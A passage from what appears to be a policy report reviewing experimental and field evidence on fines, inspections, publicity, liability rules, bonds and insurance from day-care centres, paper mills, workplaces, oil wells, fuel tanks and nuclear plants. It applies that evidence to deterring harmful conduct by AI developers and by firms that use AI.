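A small fine can also make conduct worse. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres where some parents collected their children late, keeping a teacher after hours. They counted late parents for four weeks, charged a fine for the next twelve, and then removed it. Lateness rose under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Their explanation is that the contract between parents and centre was incomplete, meaning it did not specify what would happen to a parent who was late. On this account, parents inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen, so they could treat lateness as a service with a low price.

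The economist Ariel Rubinstein was unconvinced, complaining in *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005), in a passage reproduced by the blog Econlib, that nobody had tried to control the accuracy of the research assistant's records and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers. *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, drew the further objection that lateness varied so much between centres that four weeks may be too short to establish what was normal.

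Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated their day-care experiment at ten centres, whose managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them. Six centres charged 10 shekels for each late pick-up. Lateness rose at those six, and rose further after the fine ended, but stayed flat at the other four. The increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. The second study makes it less likely that the first result came from a record-keeping error, although the same two researchers ran both.

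A penalty capped at $1 million, like the one in the invented case, could have a similar effect on a developer that had been worried about a vaguer and worse outcome, such as a public scandal. But the day-care result may depend on parents feeling guilty in front of a teacher they know. A company that already treats fines as a cost has no such guilt for a fine to remove. Neither study tested a large fine.

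### Liability in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely see how much real firms spend on care, so several have studied this choice in games. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, recruited 192 students in Germany and let the 180 who passed an arithmetic round play for real money. In each round, a player with 40 tokens could spend one to cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident wiped out another participant's savings. The table gives the average share of rounds in which players bought the precaution.

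| Rule | Injurer can pay for the whole loss | Injurer cannot |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% |

Many players bought the precaution to protect a stranger even when they were not liable, and players who were liable still took the risk about a third of the time. Purely self-interested players would never buy the precaution without liability and would always buy it with liability. Liability mainly changed the behavior of players who rated themselves as selfish, because the others often bought the precaution without it.

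Insolvency made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict Shavell's argument that injurers with too few assets take too little care, because the insolvency in this game was mild. The victim lost 50 tokens and the injurer had at most 40, so under strict liability, spending one token on care still saved the injurer an expected 1.6. Theory predicts a change in behavior only when the injurer has fewer than 25 tokens. The hypothetical developer had a quarter of the assets at which it would buy the precaution, equivalent to about six tokens in this game.

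Theory also predicts that a fine and a damages payment of equal size deter equally well. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) tested this with 308 participants in Bonn, half of them injurers and half potential victims. Injurers first chose how much to spend on preventing an accident that would cost the victim 300 points. If the accident happened, they paid nothing, paid 270 points to the victim, or paid 270 points to a charity, which stood in for a fine. They spent 49 points on average when they would owe nothing, 99 when they faced the fine and 125 when they faced damages. A self-interested injurer would have spent only 45 points under either payment, and spending 60 would have minimized the total cost of accidents and prevention.

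Participants also rated compensating the victim as much more appropriate than paying a fine, which may be why they took more care to avoid having to compensate. This would give restitution an advantage over a civil penalty of the same size. It is doubtful that the advantage carries over to diffuse harm, because each injurer in the game had one particular victim, while a pricing algorithm may affect a million tenants whom its makers will never meet. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment by Desmet and others in which players could lie to each other for profit, and the fine seemed to deter lying better than compensation did in the repeated rounds.

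### Experiments about AI

*AI devices and liability* (Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre, 2024) comes closest to testing deterrence in an AI setting. Its laboratory game involves an AI provider, a producer that sells a device, and a consumer. Making the provider and the producer liable reduced misbehavior by both.

Competition can weaken deterrence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development, with a maximum risk to themselves of either 60% or 90%. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. This fits the earlier calculation in which a rival's gain raised the penalty needed for deterrence. Deterring a developer that is losing the race may take a larger penalty than deterring the leader, and a fixed penalty can't adjust for that.

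Two other experiments from 2026 concern blame, which affects deterrence by changing the chance that a court holds a developer liable. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), mock jurors divided fault for harms involving AI systems. In two scenarios, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data, the company deploying the AI had helped to cause the harm. Only 40% and 37% of responses gave the AI system any fault in these scenarios, compared with 16% and 10% in two where the company had contributed nothing, so the jurors were not answering at random. If real juries were this reluctant, the 50% chance of liability in the invented case would be too high. But real juries listen to lawyers and deliberate, and some may blame the company directly instead of the AI system.

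In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when the researchers described an AI system as two parts, a language model and a tool that acted on its behalf, participants saw the tool as the greater cause of a harm. That would tend to shift blame from the company that trained the model to the one that built a product around it, weakening liability as a deterrent for frontier developers. Judges apply legal tests of causation, though, and could decide differently.

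### Rare disasters and few developers

Experiments are good at showing whether detection, the price of a breach or an auditor's independence changes what people do, because researchers can vary all three and see the response within months or a few years. A board's view of a disaster that has never happened is much harder to study. Accidents in Angelova and colleagues' game had a probability of 1% or 5% per round, and in Baumann and colleagues' game the probability was at least 20%. Players knew the exact odds, and Angelova and colleagues gave them a calculator and told them how many others had just had an accident. Players stood to lose less than €7 of their own money. Directors facing the invented developer's choice would be unsure of the odds, would never have seen the event, and would mostly be risking other people's money.

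The field experiments studied real firms but needed many of them, with 818 workplaces in California and 473 plants in the Gujarat audit study. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a regulator that inspected a random half of them would learn almost nothing from comparing the halves. It could instead randomize within each company, choosing which safety tests an independent team would repeat without warning, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. That would show whether evaluators report honestly, but not whether the company would act on an honest report. Diffuse harm is easier to study with field experiments because thousands of landlords, lenders and employers use AI systems. A regulator could audit some of them at random and compare their rents or error rates with the rest.

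## What fines, inspections and publicity have done in other industries

Experiments with real firms are rare, so most evidence on how companies respond to enforcement comes from surveys and official records. Criminologists who pooled this evidence found little sign that punishment alone deters companies, while economists who studied pollution and workplace safety found strong deterrence. The findings differ partly because of which firms researchers study. A fine may mainly deter firms that never had to pay it, and a study that follows only the fined firm will miss that effect.

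### The pooled evidence

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) wrote *Corporate Crime Deterrence* for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They searched 41 databases and websites for studies of legal measures against corporate wrongdoing, including breaches of civil and administrative rules. They found 265 eligible studies, but many did not report enough to calculate the size of an effect, so they summarized 106.

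The reviewers sorted the measures into groups. Punitive sanctions included fines, prosecutions and prison sentences. Regulatory policy covered whatever makes discovery more likely, such as the number of inspections or the size of an agency's budget. Multiple treatments covered studies that combined several measures whose effects couldn't be separated. The reviewers averaged the results separately for individuals, companies and geographic areas, and separated studies of a single period from those that followed the same subjects over time. Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

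The table gives the averages for companies. A positive number means less offending. Correlations run from −1 to 1 and group comparisons are in standard deviations, so the two cannot be compared.

| Measure | Kind of estimate | Number of estimates | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation, snapshot | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Group comparison, snapshot | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
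| Punitive sanctions | Correlation, over time | 2 | −0.05 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation, snapshot | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | Group comparison, snapshot | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Multiple treatments | Correlation, snapshot | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punishment alone had no reliable effect. A correlation of 0.08 would explain less than 1% of the variation in offending between companies. But this is weak evidence that fines fail, because the five group comparisons vary so much that they are consistent with either a large deterrent effect or a large harmful one. When the reviewers split the correlations by type of offense, punitive sanctions significantly deterred financial and environmental offenses by companies. However, they assumed that every study estimated the same effect, which makes the result look more certain than it is if the true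 effect differs between studies.

The results for regulatory policy conflict. Companies in the more heavily regulated groups offended much less, but the correlations weakly link more regulation to more offending. Simpson and colleagues speculated that too much regulation might provoke defiance. A simpler explanation is that regulators tend to inspect companies they already suspect, a bias that random inspections avoid.

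Studies of multiple treatments gave the most consistent result, but they don't quite test whether agencies should combine their tools. The reviewers' example of a combined measure is a survey score that adds the perceived likelihood of prosecution to the perceived likelihood of inspection. A study built on such a score does not compare an agency that uses one tool with an agency that uses several. Published studies in this group also reported significantly stronger deterrence than unpublished ones, so researchers may have left some disappointing results unpublished.

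Most of the averages rest on fewer than ten studies, and a third of the individual estimates come from studies with no control variables. Where the reviewers could compare designs, weaker ones tended to show more deterrence, as did older studies and those that relied on self-reports. Nearly half of the estimates concern environmental offenses and 30% concern financial ones, while only one estimate (0.6%) concerns consumer safety.

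Two years later, most of the same team published *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), an analysis of 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single strategy that significantly deterred companies, though the result varied with the type of study and how the effect was measured. Studies of multiple treatments again showed consistent deterrence for both individuals and companies. The researchers recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education, and expected a mixture of measures to work best.

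In its evidence map, 3ie, a nonprofit that assesses research on public programs, reports high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in the later one by Schell-Busey and colleagues. The criminologist John Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) is more favorable to the later review. He calls its conclusions credible within the considerable limits of the data, but argues that researchers should care less about counting corporate crimes and more about the harm that enforcement is meant to prevent, such as injuries to workers. In 2020, Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, three members of the team, published a plan for an updated review, *Protocol for Corporate Crime Deterrence*.

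### A fine on the mill next door

The strongest evidence that fines deter comes from American pulp and paper mills. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large mills under 23 regulatory authorities, most of them state agencies, from 1988 to 1996. Each mill's permit limited its discharges of two common water pollutants, and the mill had to report those discharges every month. The researchers could therefore identify violations whether or not an inspector had visited, which avoids a common problem in studying enforcement.

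About 2% of the mills broke a limit in an average month, but nearly half did so at least once over the nine years. Regulators inspected each mill about once a year. For 423 violations, they imposed 24 fines, ranging from $500 to $600,000 and averaging $48,000. They also took 44 formal steps that cost the mills no money directly, such as notices of noncompliance and administrative consent orders.

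Shimshack and Ward estimated how recent fines affected the probability that a mill would violate its limit in a given month. They measured the effect of a fine on that mill separately from the effect of a fine on any mill in the same jurisdiction. After a fine on any mill, the probability of a violation across the jurisdiction fell by about 64% in the following year and 27% in the year after that. The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbors, and the difference was not statistically significant. Formal steps without a fine had no detectable effect on the mill that received them or on any other mill.

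The two-thirds reduction is less dramatic in absolute terms, because an average jurisdiction had about nine of these mills and two violations a year. It means one or two fewer violations, which is still a good return on a $48,000 fine.

Mills' response to fines is also much larger than the expected penalty would predict. Total fines averaged about $2,700 per violation. Shimshack and Ward assume that mills learn from experience how strict their regulator is, and that a fine shows every mill in the state that the regulator is willing to punish. A mill might then expect bad publicity, a worse relationship with the regulator and heavier penalties for repeat offenses as well as a fine.

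Whether a fine was issued seems to have mattered much more than its size. In a second version of the analysis, a fine 1% larger was associated with a statewide violation rate only 0.11% lower, which would mean that doubling a fine cuts violations by about 7%. But the researchers treated years without a fine as fines of zero, so this estimate cannot cleanly separate the effect of a larger fine from the effect of any fine. Fines were also rare, which made each one informative. A regulator that already fined most violations would probably get less deterrence from one more.

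Mills might have responded to fines by hiding violations, as the auditors in Gujarat did, instead of preventing them. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported differently when an inspector was present and found no significant difference, including after fines. Employees also risked jail for deliberate misreporting, whereas the company paid the pollution fines. Regulators may also have fined mills during bad spells that would have ended anyway. This probably explains little of the improvement, because unexplained swings in a mill's compliance lasted three months at most and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. But the evidence comes from only 24 fines, which is a small number to generalize from.

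Their results on inspections help explain why the pooled evidence is unclear. Regulators tend to inspect mills they suspect, and before the study corrected for this, more inspections appeared to go with more violations. After the correction, inspections reduced violations, though by much less than a fine did, and the effect was mostly gone within two years. Poor methods can therefore hide deterrence as well as exaggerate it. A study that compares fined mills with unfined mills in the same state would also find almost no difference, because both groups improve after a fine.

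Other research on pollution has reached similar results. In *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the evidence, most of it from the United States, and concluded that enforcement consistently and substantially deters both the firms it targets and other firms. They found that it reduces emissions as well as violations, which is the kind of evidence about harm that Braithwaite asked for.

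Fines were a small part of what enforcement cost polluters. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012) reports that in fiscal year 2011 US enforcement forced companies to pay $168 million in fines and to invest about $19 billion in pollution control. The law presumably already required most of that investment, so it was not a punishment in the same sense as a fine. But such cases show firms that if they delay a costly safeguard, they may have to buy it anyway.

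### What managers remember of other firms' penalties

General deterrence requires managers to hear about penalties on other firms and to change their behavior because of them. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, tested both steps. They picked eight serious cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced in 2000. In one, an electroplating executive in Denver had let metals flow into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. They then telephoned companies in the same industry and state as one of these cases and interviewed the person in charge of environmental compliance at 233 of them.

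Only 42% of respondents recognized the case from their own industry, but 89% could remember some company paying a fine. The median respondent could think of eight fines anywhere in the country in the last year or two, while in Louisiana alone 31 companies paid environmental fines in a single year. When interviewers described the case as a hypothetical and asked how large the fine might be, 68% of those who guessed were too low by a factor of about ten. But respondents thought detection was likely, with a median estimate of 70%.

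Poor publicity explains some of this. According to the EPA's account of the project, only ten of the agency's press releases received wide coverage, and such coverage seemed to require a fine above $4 million or an unusually long prison sentence.

Even so, 63% of the companies said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point made them act. The most common response was to review their existing programs, but 32% bought new equipment. The researchers estimated that 10% to 20% had acted in response to the particular case they asked about.

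The survey does not fit well with the idea that companies act on the expected penalty. Respondents who could describe specific enforcement cases were more likely to have acted, but those who thought detection and a fine more likely, or who expected a larger fine, were not. Thornton and colleagues suggest that most companies already intend to comply, for reasons that include reputation and a sense of duty, and that news of a penalty reminds them to check whether their routines still work and reassures them that rivals who break the rules get caught. The survey cannot show whether knowing about cases led companies to act, since conscientious managers may simply pay more attention to enforcement news. It also relies on companies' own accounts, which the pooled reviews found make deterrence look stronger.

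The reassurance effect could matter in a race between AI developers. A much smaller penalty is enough to make a firm take a precaution if it believes its rivals will take it too, and seeing a regulator punish a rival for skipping the precaution would support that belief. If Thornton and colleagues are right, a sanction can therefore help careful developers stay careful even if it does not frighten them.

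Large companies may respond differently from small ones. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers in the electroplating and chemical industries and found that deterrence of any kind worried small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones. The general background of inspection and enforcement over many years, which they call implicit general deterrence, mattered more than any single penalty. Yet in the telephone survey, companies with 100 or more employees were more likely to say that they had acted on news of a penalty. Both findings can be true if large companies have staff who review procedures whenever something goes wrong elsewhere. A large developer would then react to a rival's fine with a review, which may or may not lead it to delay a profitable release.

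### Publicity in place of inspections

A policy at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, let researchers separate the effect of publicity from the effect of a fine. From 2009, OSHA offices sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 or, in some regions, $45,000. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties differs little from one with $39,000, so publicity was almost random near the cutoff. OSHA had not announced the policy to the public, so firms were unlikely to have adjusted to it beforehand.

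*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared other workplaces near offenders on either side of the cutoff for an OSHA press release. A press release reduced violations by 73% at workplaces in the same sector within about three miles, and it also reduced serious accidents there (American Economic Association, *Regulation by shaming*, 2020). Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve what one press release did.

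The figure of 210 inspections is less certain than the 73% reduction. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) reported the same reduction but equated it to "at least 40" inspections, which he called a conservative estimate. The conversion depends on how many neighboring workplaces are counted and how much a normal inspection achieves, and earlier research found that an inspection reduces violations at the inspected workplace by anywhere from 28% to 48%. The effect also weakens with distance, though in slides for a talk Johnson (2022) shows it lasting out to 50 kilometers. Even the equivalent of 40 inspections would be remarkable for an agency that in 2016, together with its state counterparts, inspected fewer than 1% of the workplaces it regulated.

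Since offenders just above and just below the cutoff paid nearly the same penalties, the money cannot explain the difference. Duke University, where Johnson works, quotes him as saying that company lawyers told a former OSHA director their clients worried more about the press release than the fine.

Publicity led employers to improve substantially in areas with strong unions, whether or not their own workers belonged to one, but not at all in areas with weak unions. If it worked by reminding managers that OSHA exists, it should have worked in both. Johnson's explanation is that workers with bargaining power can use bad press about a nearby employer to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The effect was also larger in places with healthy local newspapers.

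The press release had a measurable effect only where the people it informed could penalize the employer, which limits what one can conclude from the shaming result.

### When the victims are strangers

Bad publicity costs a company money mainly through the reactions of people who do business with it. Johnson describes a flavoring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer one week after OSHA publicized its safety violations. Trout pointed out that this pressure is much weaker when the victims don't do business with the company.

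Many diffuse AI harms fall on people who are not the AI company's customers. Landlords, for example, buy rent-pricing software and gain from the higher rents that tenants pay. A news story about overcharging might drive away some landlords who fear lawsuits or embarrassment, but it might also attract others by showing that the software works. The company loses business only if the law or public anger first makes its customers uncomfortable.

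An attack on a power grid would anger so many people that some would be the AI developer's customers, and customers do sometimes punish a firm for harming others. BP's profit margins and sales volumes fell after the 2010 oil spill that killed 11 workers and polluted the Gulf of Mexico, according to research that Johnson cites. But that was one of the most heavily publicized disasters of the decade, and customers punished BP only after the spill. A developer weighing a 0.5-percentage-point change in the yearly chance of disaster would discount the loss of customers as heavily as it discounts a lawsuit. If lawsuits would bankrupt it anyway, the prospect of also losing customers would not deter it further.

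Concern for reputation deters companies more when their AI products harm paying customers, for example by leaking their data or giving them bad advice, provided that the customers find out. Regulators can therefore reserve more of their limited capacity for harms to outsiders. Fines would also have to be larger for harming outsiders than for harming customers in the same way, because reputational losses add so little to the penalty.

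### Carrying these results over to AI

The mills and workplaces in these studies broke rules that inspectors could check. A mill's permit set a numerical limit, and the mill reported its own figure every month. A regulator could similarly require lenders or landlords to report error rates or price effects against a fixed limit, which would cover some of the AI harms that are spread across many people. Rare disasters can't be measured monthly, so the regulator would have to check precautions instead, and a developer can fake those on paper more easily than a mill can fake clean water. Braithwaite's warning about counting compliance instead of harm therefore applies more strongly to rare disasters.

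General deterrence may work even with so few frontier developers. Shimshack and Ward found that fining one mill changed the behavior of the others in its jurisdiction, though the average jurisdiction had only about nine large mills. Frontier developers also follow each other more closely than the companies in Thornton and colleagues' survey did, so news of a fine would reach them. But Shimshack and Ward assumed that mills respond only to their own regulator, and a developer in China would learn very little about its own risk from a fine in California.

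A $48,000 fine got the attention of a paper mill, but it can't be expected to do the same at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Even so, a regulator with a record of doing nothing may deter AI firms much more by acting once, even modestly, as long as they believe that more will follow. Continued inaction can weaken deterrence. In Shimshack and Ward's account, a mill that sees several violations go unpunished may lower its estimate of the risk. Unpunished cases have been more common in AI so far, with punishment following only 11% of the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied.

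Formal warnings look like a poor substitute for fines. Consent orders were among the steps that had no detectable effect on mills. The comparison is rough, because FTC consent orders carry the threat of later civil penalties. Still, a developer that watches a rival sign an order and pay nothing is in a position close to that of the mills.

Johnson's result about unions suggests that publicity might work better on frontier developers than on the average employer. These companies depend on a small number of researchers whom rivals would gladly hire, so their staff have the bargaining power that made the press releases effective. Factory workers who read about an unguarded machine at a nearby plant worry about their own safety, though, while researchers who object to a release worry mostly about other people. But news coverage of frontier developers is constant, so one more critical story adds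 less than a local paper's report on a poultry plant. A regulator would have to publish something outsiders did not already know, such as inspection results. Companies that merely use AI, such as landlords, employers and clinics, are closer to the workplaces Johnson studied. There are thousands of them, most people have never heard of them, and a regulator could inspect only a few.

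## What liability has done in industries prone to rare disasters

The paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study could easily pay a $48,000 fine. But the owner of a blown-out oil well or a leaking chemical dump may face a bill larger than the whole business is worth, and then has little more to fear from the law than bankruptcy. Several economists have measured how firms in such industries respond when judges or lawmakers change how much owners stand to lose. This is the closest evidence available on the rare disasters people fear from AI, but it isn't very close. Statisticians need many accidents to study, so most of this research covers leaks and spills that happen every year.

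### Moving the danger into a company that can't pay

If a poor company has little to fear from a lawsuit, a rich company might hand its dangerous work to a poor one. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) describes two early attempts to detect this. Ringleb and Wiggins argued in 1990 that small firms had multiplied in dangerous American industries during the 1970s, as the law became tougher on slow-acting hazards such as workplace carcinogens. Alberini and Austin (2002) compared toxic releases across states and found that accidents were less likely in states that impose strict liability than in states that require proof of negligence, except among the smallest firms. Both results fit the theory, but Boomhower warns that industries, states and firms of different sizes differ in many ways besides liability. For example, a small firm may have more accidents because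 its staff have less experience.

A 1998 Supreme Court ruling provided a cleaner test. Superfund, the US law on toxic sites, makes polluters pay for cleanup, which costs an average of $43 million a site. When a subsidiary can't pay, the government may pursue its parent company. Federal appeals courts in some regions used to hold a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected those standards and held that a parent is liable only if it ran the polluting site itself or abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. The ruling changed the law for about half of the plants in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020). The paper compares them with plants that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals, in regions where parents already had this protection.

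Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic material into the ground. Their output and employment hardly changed, but they made 15% to 17% fewer improvements to their production processes to prevent pollution. This suggests that they polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more. The increase in pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial condition, where the parent's liability matters most. It was also larger where executives' pay rewarded volatility, as stock options do. Shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the oral argument, so investors seem to have understood that the protection was valuable to them.

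The plants reported their own emissions, which is a weakness, but the government penalizes false reports rather than high emissions, and an audit found the figures accurate to within 3% in most industries. A bigger limitation is that the study covers routine dumping, which managers can adjust from month to month, rather than accidents. Other federal waste rules applied to these plants throughout, so the extra 5% to 9% is what liability added on top of regulation.

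An AI developer could use a subsidiary in the same way. Suppose the $20 billion firm in the invented case moves its model into a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets. Skipping the $200 million precaution would then add only $2.5 million a year to its expected liability, down from $50 million. *Bestfoods* interprets a single environmental statute, but US company law generally protects parent companies too. A legislature that relies on lawsuits against AI developers would therefore have to specify when the parent is liable.

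### Bonds for oil wells

A state can demand a bond before work begins instead of pursuing parent companies afterwards. A bond is either money that a company deposits with the state or an insurer's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the company leaves damage behind. An insurer that pays will try to recover the money from the company, so the company remains liable.

Texas began requiring bonds from some oil and gas producers in 1991, but let those with clean records pay a $100 fee instead. A 2001 law extended the requirement to all producers. They needed $2 of bond coverage per foot of well depth, or a single bond of $25,000 to $250,000 for a group of wells. Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond each year, and sometimes more than 10% to 15% if they thought the company was risky. According to Boomhower, a safe operator with five average wells might pay $330 a year, while a risky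 one might pay $2,475 and have to put up collateral. These costs mattered because many producers were tiny, and a fifth had revenue below about $33,000 a year.

Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, and renewal dates depended on when the firm had first registered. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that didn't yet.

| Outcome | Change | What the estimate compares |
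|---|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry | Up by about 6 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds | Firms renewing just before and just after the rule began |
| Oil output of the smallest 80% of remaining firms | Down about 4% | Firms with and without a bond in the same months |
| Share of departing firms that left wells unplugged | Down by about half | Years before and after |
| Violations of water rules per well | Down 14% to 19% | Years before and after |
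| Blowouts per well being drilled | Down 44% to 67% | Years before and after |

The firms that left were mostly small, and they had committed 42% more violations per well than the firms that stayed. About 22% of them had wells that would cost more than twice the firm's annual revenue to plug, compared with 9.5% of the others. But their departure explains only a small part of the improvement, because blowouts still fell by 62% among the firms that stayed, nearly as much as in the whole industry.

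The evidence on departures and output is strong, but the evidence on accidents is weaker because other things may have changed in Texas at the same time. Boomhower found no similar sudden drop in blowouts in neighboring Louisiana, which helps, but he acknowledged that the fall in water violations is hard to tell apart from an existing decline. Blowouts also dropped when the law passed in June 2001, months before any firm needed the new bond. Producers may have been cleaning up their records to get cheaper premiums. It's still odd that blowouts fell so much, because insurers had little to lose from them. A blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, while the largest standard bond was $250,000 and was payable for water pollution.

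The later version of the study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019), makes a coincidence less likely. It reports that the environmental gains came from small firms and that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reproduces a chart in which violations of water rules fall among small drillers and stay flat among large ones. A general change in drilling technology or in how strictly Texas inspected wells would probably have affected both groups.

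Bonds have been much less effective at paying for the damage. *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that in 11 of 13 states, the required bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging abandoned wells. In Texas, bonds covered only a sixth of clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) puts the state's outstanding bill at $202 million. New Mexico now requires a $150,000 bond for each of its riskiest wells, according to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). The rate Texas set in 2001 required a $6,600 bond for a well of average depth.

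So a bond that was far too small to cover the harm still drove out some of the worst operators. A similar requirement could work on the many small companies that adapt other people's AI models, since some of them have as little to lose as the smallest Texas producers. It would have less effect on the few companies that train the most capable models, because they can all afford a small bond and no insurer would expect them to disappear over a debt of $250,000.

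### Priced and unpriced insurance for fuel tanks

Since the late 1980s, the federal government has required owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them gas stations, to prove that they can pay for a leak. Owners can use a letter of credit or pass a financial test, among other options, but EPA (2014) reports that most use insurance or a state fund. Many states set up these funds after small stations complained that they could not find affordable insurance. A fund typically charged $100 a year for any tank, new or rusting, and covered the rest of its costs with a fuel tax. Trout calls it charity hazard when people take less care because they expect the government to pay for their accidents.

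Michigan, Illinois and Indiana had nearly identical state funds that paid to clean up leaks from gas stations' fuel tanks. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so station owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) followed tanks in the three states for 14 years. After the switch, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states. This drop prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

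This happened because insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One insurer's annual charge ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 extra and saved more than $5,300 in premiums over thirty years, in present value. One insurer refused to cover a bare steel system installed in 1975. Owners responded by closing or replacing leaky tanks earlier, without an inspector having to order it.

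An owner whose premium rises after a leak has a reason to hide it, and hidden leaks would make private insurance look better at preventing leaks than it is. Yin and colleagues think concealment is unlikely. Failing to report a suspected leak carried a penalty of $11,000 a day, state officials check the ground when an owner removes a tank, and buyers test the soil before they purchase a station. An insurer could also cancel the coverage of an owner who concealed a leak, while reporting one raised the premium by only 10% to 20%. These are good reasons to report, but the study would still have counted a leak as prevented if it stayed hidden until after the study ended.

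Michigan also changed its clean-up standards and narrowed owners' liability at around the same time, according to the Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board's *The Report* (2013), and this may have affected how many leaks owners reported. More importantly, Yin and colleagues compared private insurance with a fund that charged everyone the same. They found that insurance prevents more leaks when its price depends on risk, but they didn't test whether either kind is better than leaving owners uninsured and suing them.

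Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011) that fines after a leak fail because small firms go bankrupt, and that safety rules fail because regulators can't monitor every firm. Checking that a station has insurance is much easier than checking that it maintains its tanks. They found that insurance reduced toxic releases. Boomhower notes that the study used state totals, with seven states requiring private insurance, so it can't show how individual firms responded.

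In 2013, however, Michigan's advisory board concluded that private insurance was "not the best method" of providing reliable protection from leaks, and urged the state to return to a public fund. Several members represented fuel retailers and oil companies, which would benefit from subsidized coverage. The board was also more concerned with financing clean-ups than with preventing leaks. Its conclusion can be compatible with the statistical result, because an insurer that turns away dangerous tanks and disputes claims may be good at preventing leaks but unreliable in paying for clean-ups.

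### Nuclear plants and oil tankers

Nuclear power is a closer parallel, since a single accident could cost more than any operator owns. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act caps liability at the largest amount of insurance available to the industry. A plant's own policy pays first, and if that isn't enough, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute to a shared pool. Operators also insure their property largely through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants, and the insurer has a reason to inspect them.

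Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how they manage risk, not just on whether they meet the legal minimum. This is evidence that the people who price the risk pay attention to safety. It is much harder to establish whether the liability system has made plants safer. The act covers all American commercial reactors, so there's no comparison group, and federal officials licensed and inspected the same plants throughout. Serious accidents are also so rare that, as with the 1% disaster discussed earlier, decades without one would prove little. In theory the cap weakens deterrence and the shared pool strengthens it, but nobody can observe the two effects separately.

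A nuclear operator also has a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on liability. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a nearly new reactor, which its owner would have lost under any legal system. If an attacker used an AI model to shut down a power grid, the developer would still have the model. An order to suspend or delete it would impose the kind of loss that a nuclear operator suffers from the meltdown itself.

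The effect of liability on oil spills is also hard to isolate. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The act raised shipowners' liability, made them prove that they could pay, and began a long phase-out of single-hull tankers. Much less oil spilled into American waters in the following years, but all three changes came from the same law. Comparing American and foreign waters doesn't separate their effects either, because international rules soon began to require double hulls too. One useful test would be to look at spills that a second hull can't prevent, such as those from overfilling a tank during loading. If these fell as fast as spills from groundings, double hulls can't explain the whole decline, although better inspections still might.

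### When insurers could regulate AI developers

Trout tries to work out from cases like these when insurance makes an industry safer. Insurance tends to make people less careful because someone else will pay, an effect known as moral hazard. He argues that insurance reduces harm only if firms were taking too little care to begin with and the insurer's pricing, monitoring and conditions more than offset the moral hazard.

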